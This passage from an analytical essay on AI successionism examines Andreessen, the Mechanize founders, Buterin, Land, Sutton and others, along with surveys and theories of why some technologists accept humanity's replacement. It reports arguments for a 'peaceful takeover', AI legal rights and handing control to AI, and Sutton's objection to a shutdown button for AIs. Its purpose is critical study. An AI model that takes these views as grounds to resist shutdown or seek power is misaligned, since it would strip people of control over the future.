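What stands between these beliefs and successionism is that Andreessen values machines for what they do for people. He says the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is", that all the machines "work for us", and that people will always be the masters of technology. His position can be put as three premises:

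1. More growth is always better.
2. Anyone who holds growth back does harm.
3. Growth is good only because of what it does for people.

Suppose an economy that provides for people grows by 3 per cent a year. Machines could make it grow by 4 per cent if they were given all the land, energy and materials now used for food, homes and holidays. After a century, the first economy would be about 19 times its present size and the second about 50 times.

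Under the third premise, the second economy is worthless because nobody is left to benefit from it. Without that premise, it is more than twice as good as the first, and a government that reserved farmland for humans would be doing harm. Someone could reach this conclusion without disliking people, just by continuing to admire growth after forgetting that it was meant to benefit them.

Andreessen never defends the third premise, that the machine serves us, as a value. He uses it to describe what he thinks markets do, and he doesn't discuss what people should do if markets stopped serving them. So his case depends on whether the description will remain true.

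One of Andreessen's reasons is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from surgery. Andreessen says that in a free market this guarantees high employment whatever the level of technology.

But the surgeon needs a secretary because her time is limited. If a company can build another robot whenever that is profitable, and the robot does a secretary's work for €5 a day, including the cost of the robot, nobody will pay a human more than €5 a day for the same work. The secretary might still find a job, but he couldn't live on the wage. During the 300 years of rising wages that Andreessen cites as proof that technology raises pay, people still had to do the work that machines could not.

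He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it creates and the rest goes to society. This is a strong argument for innovation when the customers are human, but in the economy Critch fears, where machines sell to other machines, most of the benefit would go to machines.

Even calling people the ultimate resource is a weaker defense of them than it seems. Simon argued that more people have more ideas, which lead to more progress. By that reasoning, an AI that had better ideas at a lower cost would be a better resource. Andreessen clearly values people in other ways, since he writes about flourishing and "becoming fully human", but his arguments are in other passages.

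He also accepts as "undoubtedly true" that technology takes choices away from people as machines make decisions for them, which is more than a master of technology should concede. He says material abundance more than makes up for this by giving people freedom to live as they like. Many people would accept that trade for navigation or bookkeeping, but it is less attractive for wars and elections, especially if they could not later reverse it.

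### Inventions that arrive when they can

Andreessen closes by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they argue that machines will eventually do every human job whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers may delay the water but won't stop it from reaching the bottom.

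Their evidence is mainly historical. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and people tend to invent it soon after it becomes possible, often more than once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied to patent the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer gave notice of an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues think AI fits this pattern. By their estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

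Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. Without Bell, people would still have had telephones. But Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them. Cases like theirs show what happens when several people pursue the same invention, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when governments and most of the public oppose it.

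Histories of invention also leave out most of the things that people could have invented but didn't. Occasionally someone invents one of them long after it became possible. The materials for a hot-air balloon had been available for well over a thousand years before the Montgolfier brothers sent people up in one in 1783.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and the number zero.

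The resemblance is striking, but there were also large differences. The Aztecs built their cities without iron tools or carts, although people in the region had put wheels on small clay animals. Zero reached Europe from India by way of the Arab world, so the Spanish had not invented it independently. The comparison suggests that large farming societies tend to end up with cities and taxes, but it does not show that they develop the same technologies "in roughly the same order", as Barnett and colleagues claim.

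### Technologies that people held back

Governments have sometimes stopped a technology, and Barnett and colleagues respond to this objection with two examples. The United States almost stopped building nuclear power stations, but it could burn coal and gas instead. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation and nobody does it, but it would take decades to give a country any advantage. They conclude that people can go without a technology if it has a good substitute or its benefits come slowly, but not if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

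Some strong historical cases support them. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press well enough to stop Protestantism, smugglers took the designs of British textile machines abroad, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

They regard nuclear weapons as the real test, because nothing else can replace them. The record is more mixed than they suggest. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and about 180 do not, including many that could build them. South Africa made six and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments failed to prevent the bomb, but they have had considerable control over who has it and what happens to it.

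That may not be enough for AI. A bomb in storage does nothing, but a single company with a capable enough system could put millions of people out of work, or worse. Still, the example shows that even an overwhelming military advantage doesn't lead every country to the same choice.

This argument also risks being circular, because whenever a ban succeeds, Barnett and colleagues can say that the banned technology's advantages must have been too small or too slow. To make a real prediction, they would need a way to measure the advantages before anyone knows whether the ban will work. They do argue reasonably that AI's advantages will be large, since it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work.

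They also concede that governments may be able to delay and regulate a technology, which matters more than they suggest. China kept the secret of silk-making from the West for centuries, even though silk was very valuable. If governments restrained AI for as long as they have restrained cloning, the delay would be longer than most supporters of a pause ask for. People could use that time to learn how to make AI systems safe and to decide who should own them.

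In *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago argues that people can also choose which technologies to develop first. The order can matter as much as which technologies people eventually develop. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it arrives before an engineered virus than after.

Other readers accept the determinism and find it frightening. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technological determinist asks what will happen to citizens once governments no longer need their work. They would have to depend on the kindness of rulers or on the political power of people who do nothing of economic value, and the writer thinks neither is reliable.

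### A peaceful takeover

Barnett and colleagues discuss whether full automation would be good only in a short section at the end of their essay. They expect cures that greatly lengthen life, an end to chronic pain, and a greater capacity for joy. All these benefits go to humans, so they keep Andreessen's third premise. They don't explain what people would do in a fully automated economy or who would be in charge of it.

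Barnett has since been more explicit in replies to critics. He thinks it would be wrong for AIs to seize power by force, but he would probably welcome a peaceful takeover in which AIs acquired legal rights and people willingly handed over power through trade and law. This is control successionism, though he is concerned for the people who would lose control. He expects them to live on dividends, welfare, charity and a few jobs in which customers prefer a human, and says it would be bad if many became destitute.

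It matters what counts as willingly. A farmer who sells his land to an AI company because he can no longer compete has agreed to the sale. A hundred million such sales could leave humanity with very little land, even though nobody agreed to that outcome.

Andreessen would presumably dislike this future for another reason. He compares people living on a universal basic income to "zoo animals" farmed by the state, and says man was meant to be useful and proud. He and Barnett both want AI to advance quickly, but if Barnett is right about where it leads, most people will live on the kind of income Andreessen objects to.

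### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, also worries that people could end up as somebody else's animals. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he agrees that technology has done immense good and that delaying it is harmful. But he regards AI as a new type of mind that could become the planet's "new apex species", whereas Andreessen had called humans "the apex predator".

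Buterin asked people which depiction of a future with superintelligent AI they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, where people live comfortably for about 400 years while AIs called Minds run everything. Buterin thinks the humans in these books are little more than pets.

Buterin finds the world of *Star Trek*, where humans command intelligent computers, more appealing but unstable. He compares it to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and would soon talk the child into signing a release. He also expects civilizations in which humans step back to outcompete those in which they insist on control. He therefore accepts much of what Land says about competition, but he sees that competition as a problem to solve.

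He responds to determinism by arguing that people have often steered technology. Solar panels became cheap, he argues, because decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for research, not because they were "a preordained part of the energy tech tree". The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to protect it. He says that an inexorable "techno-capital machine" did not solve these problems.

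Barnett and colleagues could fit both cases into their theory. Manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and solar panels might have become cheap anyway, only later. For AI, the disagreement is about whether machines that replace people have a good enough substitute.

Barnett and colleagues argue that machines that help workers can't match machines that replace them, and they use cleaning as an example. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The example is convincing about labour but less so about control, because the owner of the rooms can tell all thousand robots what she wants in a minute. Keeping people in charge of the goals need not slow the work down much, provided the machines keep following instructions.

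Buterin doubts that machines much more intelligent than their owners would listen to them for long. He therefore proposes making people more capable instead, first with AI tools that work alongside them, then with devices that connect brains to computers, and perhaps eventually by uploading minds. In the meantime he wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without concentrating power, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software.

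Buterin's January 2025 update, *d/acc: one year later*, again warns that AI built in the wrong way could permanently disempower humanity, and its proposals go further than his earlier ones. According to a summary by ChainCatcher (2025), a cryptocurrency news site, he would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. He also wants a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. Andreessen would presumably call using such a mechanism a form of murder. Buterin shows that someone can be enthusiastic about technology without believing that all restraint is harmful.

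Whether Buterin rejects succession altogether depends on the definition. An uploaded mind could become posthuman, and Torres would count that as the end of the species. But Buterin wants existing people to become whatever comes next and to keep "meaningful agency over the world", while a successionist is content for other minds to take over.

Buterin answers people who think humans are too cruel to deserve the future by asking, "compared to what?" Cats don't give up eating mice on ethical grounds, and the Sun can't consider the life it will one day destroy. Humans are the only beings we know of that sometimes try to do good. But a successionist could compare humans with an AI that is kinder than any of them, and by this standard the AI would have the better claim to the future. Buterin's argument that people should keep their freedom is stronger, because they can want freedom however kind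 their keepers are.

### Whether the manifestos misread Land

People who take Land seriously tend to be unimpressed by Andreessen. Lê thinks Silicon Valley's accelerationists have mistaken a philosophy of human extinction for a promise of something close to paradise. A blogger who still identifies as an accelerationist complains in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* that e/acc is only market optimism rebranded, without the revolutionary sentiment. In the blogger's account, the older accelerationists wanted to release desires that capitalism creates but cannot satisfy. The complaint is fair to both men, since Land doesn't promise people abundance and Andreessen wants to overturn only regulation.

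Benjamin Noys, the critic who named accelerationism, is less willing to let Land's followers distance themselves from such misunderstandings. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) argues that the misunderstandings grew out of tensions in accelerationism itself. Noys says e/acc borrows from Land and science fiction, and turns the dystopia of corporations that behave like living beings into a promise. He also compares accelerationism to Futurism, because he thinks both made technology into a mythic force, so that people stopped asking who controls it.

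Noys's criticism fits Andreessen well. If the techno-capital machine never ends and everyone ought to propel it, people cannot also be its masters, because a master has to be able to stop it. Andreessen rejects Land's conclusion but keeps a view of the process that leaves him no way to prevent it. He may not have taken that view only from Land, though. He also cites the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil for the idea that technological advances speed up further advances, and Kurzweil expects humans to benefit.

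Noys also dismisses merging with technology as a "pseudo-solution". This objection would count against Buterin if merging were all he proposed, but most of his essay is about who should have power over technology and how to keep any one group from monopolizing it. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) also looks for a way to accept Land's challenge without giving up human agency. It treats Land as accelerationism's sharpest thinker and tries to answer his best arguments directly instead of borrowing his phrases.

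## How far these writings explain today's successionism

Critics of successionism often blame Land, Verdon and Andreessen for it. Vox more cautiously says that the idea had been spreading among technologists for about a decade and that e/acc amplified it after 2022. Reading the texts more closely will not settle either claim, because both are about causes.

If these writings turned people into successionists, those people should cite them, should have changed their minds after reading them, and should argue in similar ways. Such evidence would support the claim without proving it, because someone can quote Verdon in defence of a view she already held, and two people can arrive at the same view separately. Proof would require knowing whether she would have become a successionist without Verdon's posts, which nobody can observe. Dates can still rule out some influences, since a post from 2022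 cannot have shaped a view someone held in 1988.

### People who held the view first

The idea that machines will succeed humans is older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that people were creating their own successors, and that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He wanted people to destroy every machine before this could happen.

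The roboticist Hans Moravec expected something similar and didn't mind. His book *Mind Children* came out in 1988, six years before Land's *Meltdown* and 34 years before e/acc. Kulveit quotes Moravec saying that he is less alarmed than many people because he considers future machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec accepts succession because the machines would take after us, whereas an AI with nothing human about it could satisfy Verdon if it were intelligent and kept growing.

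Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly argued with Elon Musk in 2015 about whether digital minds should take over. According to Vox, Page thought that people should let them, and accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. The physicist Max Tegmark, who witnessed the argument, wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. This view closely resembles Verdon's e/acc, which did not exist for another seven years. Page could have read Land's blog by then, though nobody has shown that he did. The word "speciesism" originated outside accelerationism, with the psychologist Richard Ryder, who coined it in 1970 to condemn the mistreatment of animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous.

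Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in March 2025. Later that year, David Price wrote about him in a Wall Street Journal essay on people Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". In the passages that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

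Other outlets made the essay sound more alarming as they passed it on. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* fairly describes these people as "pretty okay" with humanity's replacement, but the headline overstates their view. Sutton spoke openly, and he said he would not mind the outcome, not that he hoped for it.

Sutton quoted Moravec in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", and the comparison of AIs to children also comes from Moravec. Verdon could in principle have influenced Sutton too, since Sutton's best-known statements on succession date from after e/acc began.

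Daniel Faggella's ideas are harder to trace. According to a WIRED excerpt that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, he holds that the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Like Verdon, he wants whatever is valuable to spread as far as possible through the universe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an essay of his from 2023, so the dates don't rule out an influence on him. But Faggella thinks the successor must be worthy, so people have to work out what would make it worthy before they build it, whereas Verdon mostly leaves that selection to competition.

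The same paper mentions a more extreme case, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion called Way of the Future, whose followers would worship a "Godhead" based on AI. This attempt also came seven years before e/acc.

Musk's own view seems to have changed since his argument with Page. In 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) records that in October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He didn't say in the post what would happen to people afterwards, but Teslo thinks he has made peace with the possibility of succession. If she is right, his attitude changed while his picture of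 the future stayed much the same. He had known the idea for at least twelve years, so exposure to it alone cannot explain the change.

Similar language is even weaker evidence of influence than dates. Teslo considers Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man" the best account of the wish for humanity to make way for AI. Davis calls humans "an intermediary step", which is close to Land's "temporary host", then adds "A bootloader, if you will", which is Musk's image. Based on her wording alone, a reader could trace her ideas to either man.

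### Whether e/acc made the idea more popular

Land, Verdon and Andreessen therefore cannot be the original source of successionism, but they could still have spread it. Vox cites e/acc's ties to powerful people as evidence that it did. Andreessen listed its thinkers among his saints. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me".

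These examples show that e/acc was fashionable among influential people, but not that they adopted its view of humanity. Andreessen wants a human population of 50 billion. Tan may simply have liked economic growth, and Altman's joke was a boast about speed. In November 2026 Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Unlike the joke, it is about succession, though a company statement made while the public is turning against AI is not conclusive evidence of its leaders' private views either.

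The movement may also have made it easier to talk about humanity's replacement without embarrassment. This is plausible because people are more willing to voice an odd opinion once it has a name and many cheerful supporters. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many people held the view before and after May 2022.

### Two symposiums

Much of the public evidence about successionists comes from events that Faggella organized. One of them, a 2025 symposium in San Francisco, drew about 100 people to a $30 million mansion, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025). Faggella told WIRED that the event was about "posthuman transition", not about AI that would serve forever as a tool.

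Sigal Samuel attended the New York symposium in September 2025 for Vox. The invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences included guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

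Samuel takes the guest list as a sign that successionism is not a fringe view. The list does show that some people who build AI are interested in the subject, and a few of them can have more influence than a million other people if they make the important decisions. But attending a meeting does not mean agreeing with its organizer, as Carson's presence shows. And if this really was the only such room in the country, successionists are a small minority nearly everywhere else.

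The guests also had different reasons. A biologist at the drinks afterwards wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution. He accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. The AI company researcher who said he was okay with human extinction was much closer to Moravec than to Verdon, because his argument depended on what machines inherit from human writing. He would probably have cared less about that inheritance if he had got the idea from e/acc.

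### What surveys have asked

Pollsters have mostly asked whether people expect a catastrophe. They do not seem to have asked AI researchers or the public directly, in any published survey, whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. A good survey on that question could settle how common successionism is.

The largest survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the question's wording, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of them put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment above 10 per cent. For one version of the question, which 1,321 people answered, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. These figures measure only what researchers expect, so they cannot be used to count successionists.

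American adults answered similar questions in a survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, the 2024 report on it, found that 47.9 per cent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they think humans could control AI but will fail to.

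The polling firm Blue Rose Research came closer to asking about approval when it polled a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68 per cent want humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent view a future run by AI negatively, 59 per cent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72 per cent oppose legal rights for AI. These answers are good evidence that most Americans oppose control successionism.

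The other 41 per cent would not necessarily be happy under a superintelligence. When the firm asked about a world without work, for example, 65 per cent rejected it, but only 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent were unsure. The questions are also about futures in which people still exist and are governed, so the answers provide little evidence about experiential successionism.

The only evidence about the views of people who work on AI is impressionistic. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI, with a larger share inside the companies. This is one observer's guess about the people she meets, and it covers support for letting AI make decisions, not for letting it replace humans. Teslo says the latter view doesn't seem common, though she has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all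 humans to disappear if something better took their place.

Guesses based on personal acquaintance can be badly wrong, because people who go to the same events tend to think alike. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience before a public event at Harvard about the dangers of AI. On average, they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent, about three times the AI researchers' mean of 16.2 per cent. Part of the difference comes from changes in the question and from the two years between the surveys. Still, anyone who had met only that audience would have misjudged what AI researchers think.

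### Handover without e/acc

Some of the people most willing to give up human control belong to the communities that e/acc set out to oppose. Williams argues that handoverism is mainstream among effective altruists. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, a company founded by people worried about AI safety, think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems.

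Supporters of this view compare it with self-driving cars. If statistics showed that machines drove more safely than people, it would make sense for people to drive much less. Likewise, if an AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any human, they think that refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. This argument depends only on concern for human lives and confidence that the machines will protect them well, not on any claim about entropy, capitalism or the will of the universe.

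Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Williams doesn't believe him, and points to his earlier writing and to more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. Mills notes that Amodei has spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if humans would make worse decisions. A person can hold both of these opinions without being a successionist, because letting AI make some decisions doesn't mean giving it control over everything else.

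Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks that much of the industry silently expects AI to take over running society. He criticized this expectation in a lecture at Harvard, which he adapted as the essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), where he stresses that he speaks for himself. He told his audience that people agree on it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it's good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

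Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, offers an even less ideological explanation. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but have no better plan for what to do after building superintelligence. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build it. If he is right, a company could end up giving control to machines even if hardly anyone there is a successionist.

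Land and the founders of Mechanize also say that the process cannot be stopped, so their writings may have encouraged this sense of inevitability. But anyone who works at an AI company can see the systems improving from month to month and rival companies refusing to wait, and would probably conclude that stopping would be difficult without reading these writings.

### Relief from a painful thought

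Kulveit's theory, published in October 2025, starts with people in that position. Most of them know the basic argument that minds much more powerful than ours would probably not leave us in charge, but they are working to create such minds anyway. This is uncomfortable because nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. They also feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side of history. People have learned from the past few centuries that progress makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this kind of progress could kill them.

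Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her work will lead to machines replacing everyone. She could ease the discomfort by deciding that the chance is much lower, that a less careful company would do the same work if she stopped, or that replacement would not be a catastrophe. The last belief would let her see herself as a hero again, with history on her side, and expect a good future even if machines replace everyone. Kulveit regards this last solution as less common than the others but unsurprising.

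Kulveit thinks people usually assemble such an ideology from ideas already in circulation, and he quotes Verdon's thermodynamics as one of these. Others include Moravec's children, guilt about what humans have done to animals, the campaign against prejudice, and the claim by Mechanize's founders that the future is already written. Many of these ideas can substitute for one another, so an engineer who finds entropy unconvincing can think of AIs as her children instead. If Kulveit is right, there might have been nearly as many successionists without e/acc, though they would have had different slogans.

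The theory predicts that successionism will be most common among people close to the development of advanced AI, and that it will grow as that AI gets nearer. The little evidence available is consistent with this. Most Americans dislike the idea of AI rule, while reporters keep finding people in the industry who accept it. Musk also fits the prediction. He used to warn about the people building advanced AI, but since his 2014 tweet about the bootloader he has co-founded OpenAI and founded xAI.

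However, people who already like the idea of machine minds may be more likely to go into AI research. The work would then attract successionists instead of producing them, and an outside observer would see the same result. The theory also fits both an engineer who plays down the risk and one who embraces extinction, so it explains why builders look for some kind of relief much better than it explains why a few of them find it in successionism.

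The theory that successionism comes from guilt among today's engineers also doesn't account well for people who aren't in their position. Faggella is a market researcher. Moravec did build robots, but he published *Mind Children* when human-level AI seemed decades away and few people worried about it. Guilt can explain why today's engineers took up his idea, but not why he had it.

Kulveit adds AI itself as a newer influence. Chatbots that claim to be conscious can win attention and protection from their users, and some of them talk about a partnership between humans and AI or about cosmic evolution. Companies have the opposite incentive, to make their systems seem harmless and content to serve, so he is unsure of the overall effect. But someone could now pick up a mild form of successionism from a chatbot without reading any of the writings that helped train it.

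### Habits of thought in San Francisco

Another explanation is the culture in which many AI researchers live. Technology workers in San Francisco often distrust human judgement, with some reason, since they have watched software overtake people at one task after another. Many also revere mathematics. Training an AI model means choosing a number that measures success and adjusting the model until the number improves. Someone who does this every day may find it natural to ask which number the universe should maximize. People with this habit would have been receptive to Verdon's measure of civilization, but they didn't get the habit from him.

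The culture also encourages moral abstraction. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she loves her old dog for its loyalty, its warmth and the way it greets her at the door. The friend then offers her a robot in its place that is better in all three respects. Most people would conclude that her list had left something out. Someone used to abstract reasoning is more likely to trust the list. If he then decides that intelligence and happiness are what matter about humanity, he may see no loss in replacing humans with beings that have more of both.

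Abstraction has also done much good. People who asked why their own suffering mattered, and noticed that strangers and animals suffer too, came to treat both better. Kulveit points out that successionists draw on this success when they call defending humanity bigotry, as Page did with Musk. The habit of abstraction may therefore be strongest in people who take morality seriously, which would explain why some successionists seem kind.

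Where people live doesn't seem to determine whether they hold successionist views. Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and Sutton's university is in Edmonton. If culture is the cause, it is probably the culture of AI research more than that of a particular city.

Status may also play a part. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Jasmine Sun, who studies Silicon Valley like an anthropologist, describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label there. People gain status by building something disruptive and boasting about it, such as by promising to automate all human labour. If this explains much of successionism, people will sound more relaxed about humanity's replacement in public than they feel in private. The New York symposium suggests the opposite. Its guests knew that outsiders considered their view taboo, and Samuel could attend only if she named nobody except the keynote speakers.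 Perhaps the view raises a person's standing among colleagues but lowers it with everyone else.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Successionists explain their views more simply, by saying that they heard good arguments. Shapiro writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that he used to believe humans are a stepping stone to machine life. He no longer does, but he still finds the case for it compelling. He thinks Tegmark put it best in *Life 3.0*. Simple organisms can change only by evolving, humans can also learn, and machines could redesign their hardware as well. Tegmark is a prominent campaigner against building uncontrolled superintelligence, so a reader can learn the argument for succession from someone who is trying to prevent it.

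Reasons and other causes can together lead someone to a view. An engineer's discomfort may determine which arguments she looks for and how carefully she checks them, and one of those arguments may still convince her. This doesn't settle whether anyone should be less confident in her conclusion. Researchers would have to study how people change their minds to find out how much each cause contributes.

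If e/acc has had a large effect, people should start making successionist remarks soon after they begin reading Verdon or Land, and should make them more often than similar people who read neither. Old posts and messages could show whether they did, particularly those from just before and after May 2022. The arguments people use would also help identify where their views came from. Someone who repeats that the universe favours intelligence probably got the idea from e/acc, but arguments about children or speciesism could have come from many places.

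Researchers could test Kulveit's theory by anonymously surveying engineers when they join an AI company and again three years later, and doing the same with similar engineers at banks. The survey would need separate questions about giving up control and about human extinction. Suppose that 5 per cent of each group accept extinction at the start, and that the figure rises to 12 per cent at the AI companies and 6 per cent at the banks. Working in AI would then account for about 6 percentage points of the increase. If 12 per cent of the AI recruits had accepted extinction on their first day and the figure had stayed the same, the job would have attracted people who already held successionist views, rather than leading them to adopt those views.

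This would not distinguish the engineers' discomfort from the influence of their colleagues. Following people who leave AI for other technology jobs but stay in San Francisco would help, because they no longer need to justify building AI but keep most of their friends and habits of thought. If they soon lose interest in successionism, discomfort was probably the main cause.

Reasons are the easiest to test, because a person who believes something for a reason should give it up when the reason fails. Someone who welcomes succession because machines will have wonderful experiences should become much less keen on it if she learns that they have none. Verdon's followers can be tested in a similar way now, since England's equation doesn't support Verdon's reading of it. Those who accept this and still believe that machines should inherit the future probably never believed it because of the physics.

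## Whether an ideological origin discredits a belief

Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks it would be good for machines to inherit the world, then discovers that she came to believe this because it made her feel better about her job. She may sense that the discovery counts against the belief without being able to say how. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan (2019) calls this unease genealogical anxiety, the worry that learning about the accidental origins of our beliefs and values will cast doubt on them. Philosophers disagree about when the worry is rational. The question is difficult partly because the worry resembles the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from.

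### A skin disease and a coin

Karl Marx may have had hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonizing skin disease that can reportedly cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that this explains his views on alienation, or workers' estrangement from their own work. Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that even a correct diagnosis would cast no doubt on the theory. Rejecting the theory requires finding a flaw in the reasons Marx gave for it. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that the belief is false.

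Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. At about the same time, Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who had lost his post in Berlin, distinguished how someone arrives at a theory from whether it is well supported. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have been answering the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. His distinction also applies to effective accelerationism, which began partly as a joke on Twitter. Having a history doesn't in itself discredit an idea, since every idea has one.

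Some origins do matter, though. If someone decided what to believe by flipping a coin, the belief might happen to be true, but she would have no reason to keep it once she remembered the coin. Kahane's account of what has gone wrong can be put as a short argument:

1. She holds the belief because of some process P.
2. P does not track the truth of the matter.
3. So her belief is unjustified, unless it has other support.

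This is a debunking argument. It avoids the genetic fallacy because it concludes that she lacks a good reason for the belief, not that the belief is false.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't make his belief in relativity unjustified. A critic has to show that such causes fully explain the belief and that good reasons played no part.

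The cause of a belief is often also a good reason to hold it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of a man who believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. A critic who tells an engineer "you only believe that because you work in AI" therefore has to justify the word "only", since her work may have taught her something relevant.

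A bad cause can also lead someone to good reasons for a belief. Perhaps Marx's illness gave him the idea of alienation, and he then looked for arguments and found sound ones. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalization, in which the original motive also distorts the person's judgement of the arguments. An engineer who decided that succession was acceptable and then read ten essays on machine consciousness might have found good reasons or might have been rationalizing.

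### What being persuaded is worth

Debunking a belief removes its support without supporting the opposite belief. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a patient's positive test result came from a contaminated laboratory knows no more than she did before she ordered the test. She has no new evidence that the patient is healthy, as she would if a reliable laboratory had returned a negative result.

Suppose that before anyone persuaded her, the engineer would have given a probability of 0.2 to the claim that succession would be good. Imagine 100 claims that seem equally plausible, of which 20 are true and 80 are false. If an ideology persuades people of 60 per cent of such claims, whether or not they are true, they will come to believe 12 true claims and 48 false ones. Since 12 of those 60 claims are true, the probability is still 0.2.

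Now suppose people become persuaded in a way that depends partly on the truth, so that they accept 60 per cent of the true claims but only 30 per cent of the false ones. They will believe 12 true claims and 24 false ones, and 12 out of 36 is about 0.33. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(true, given that she is persuaded) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

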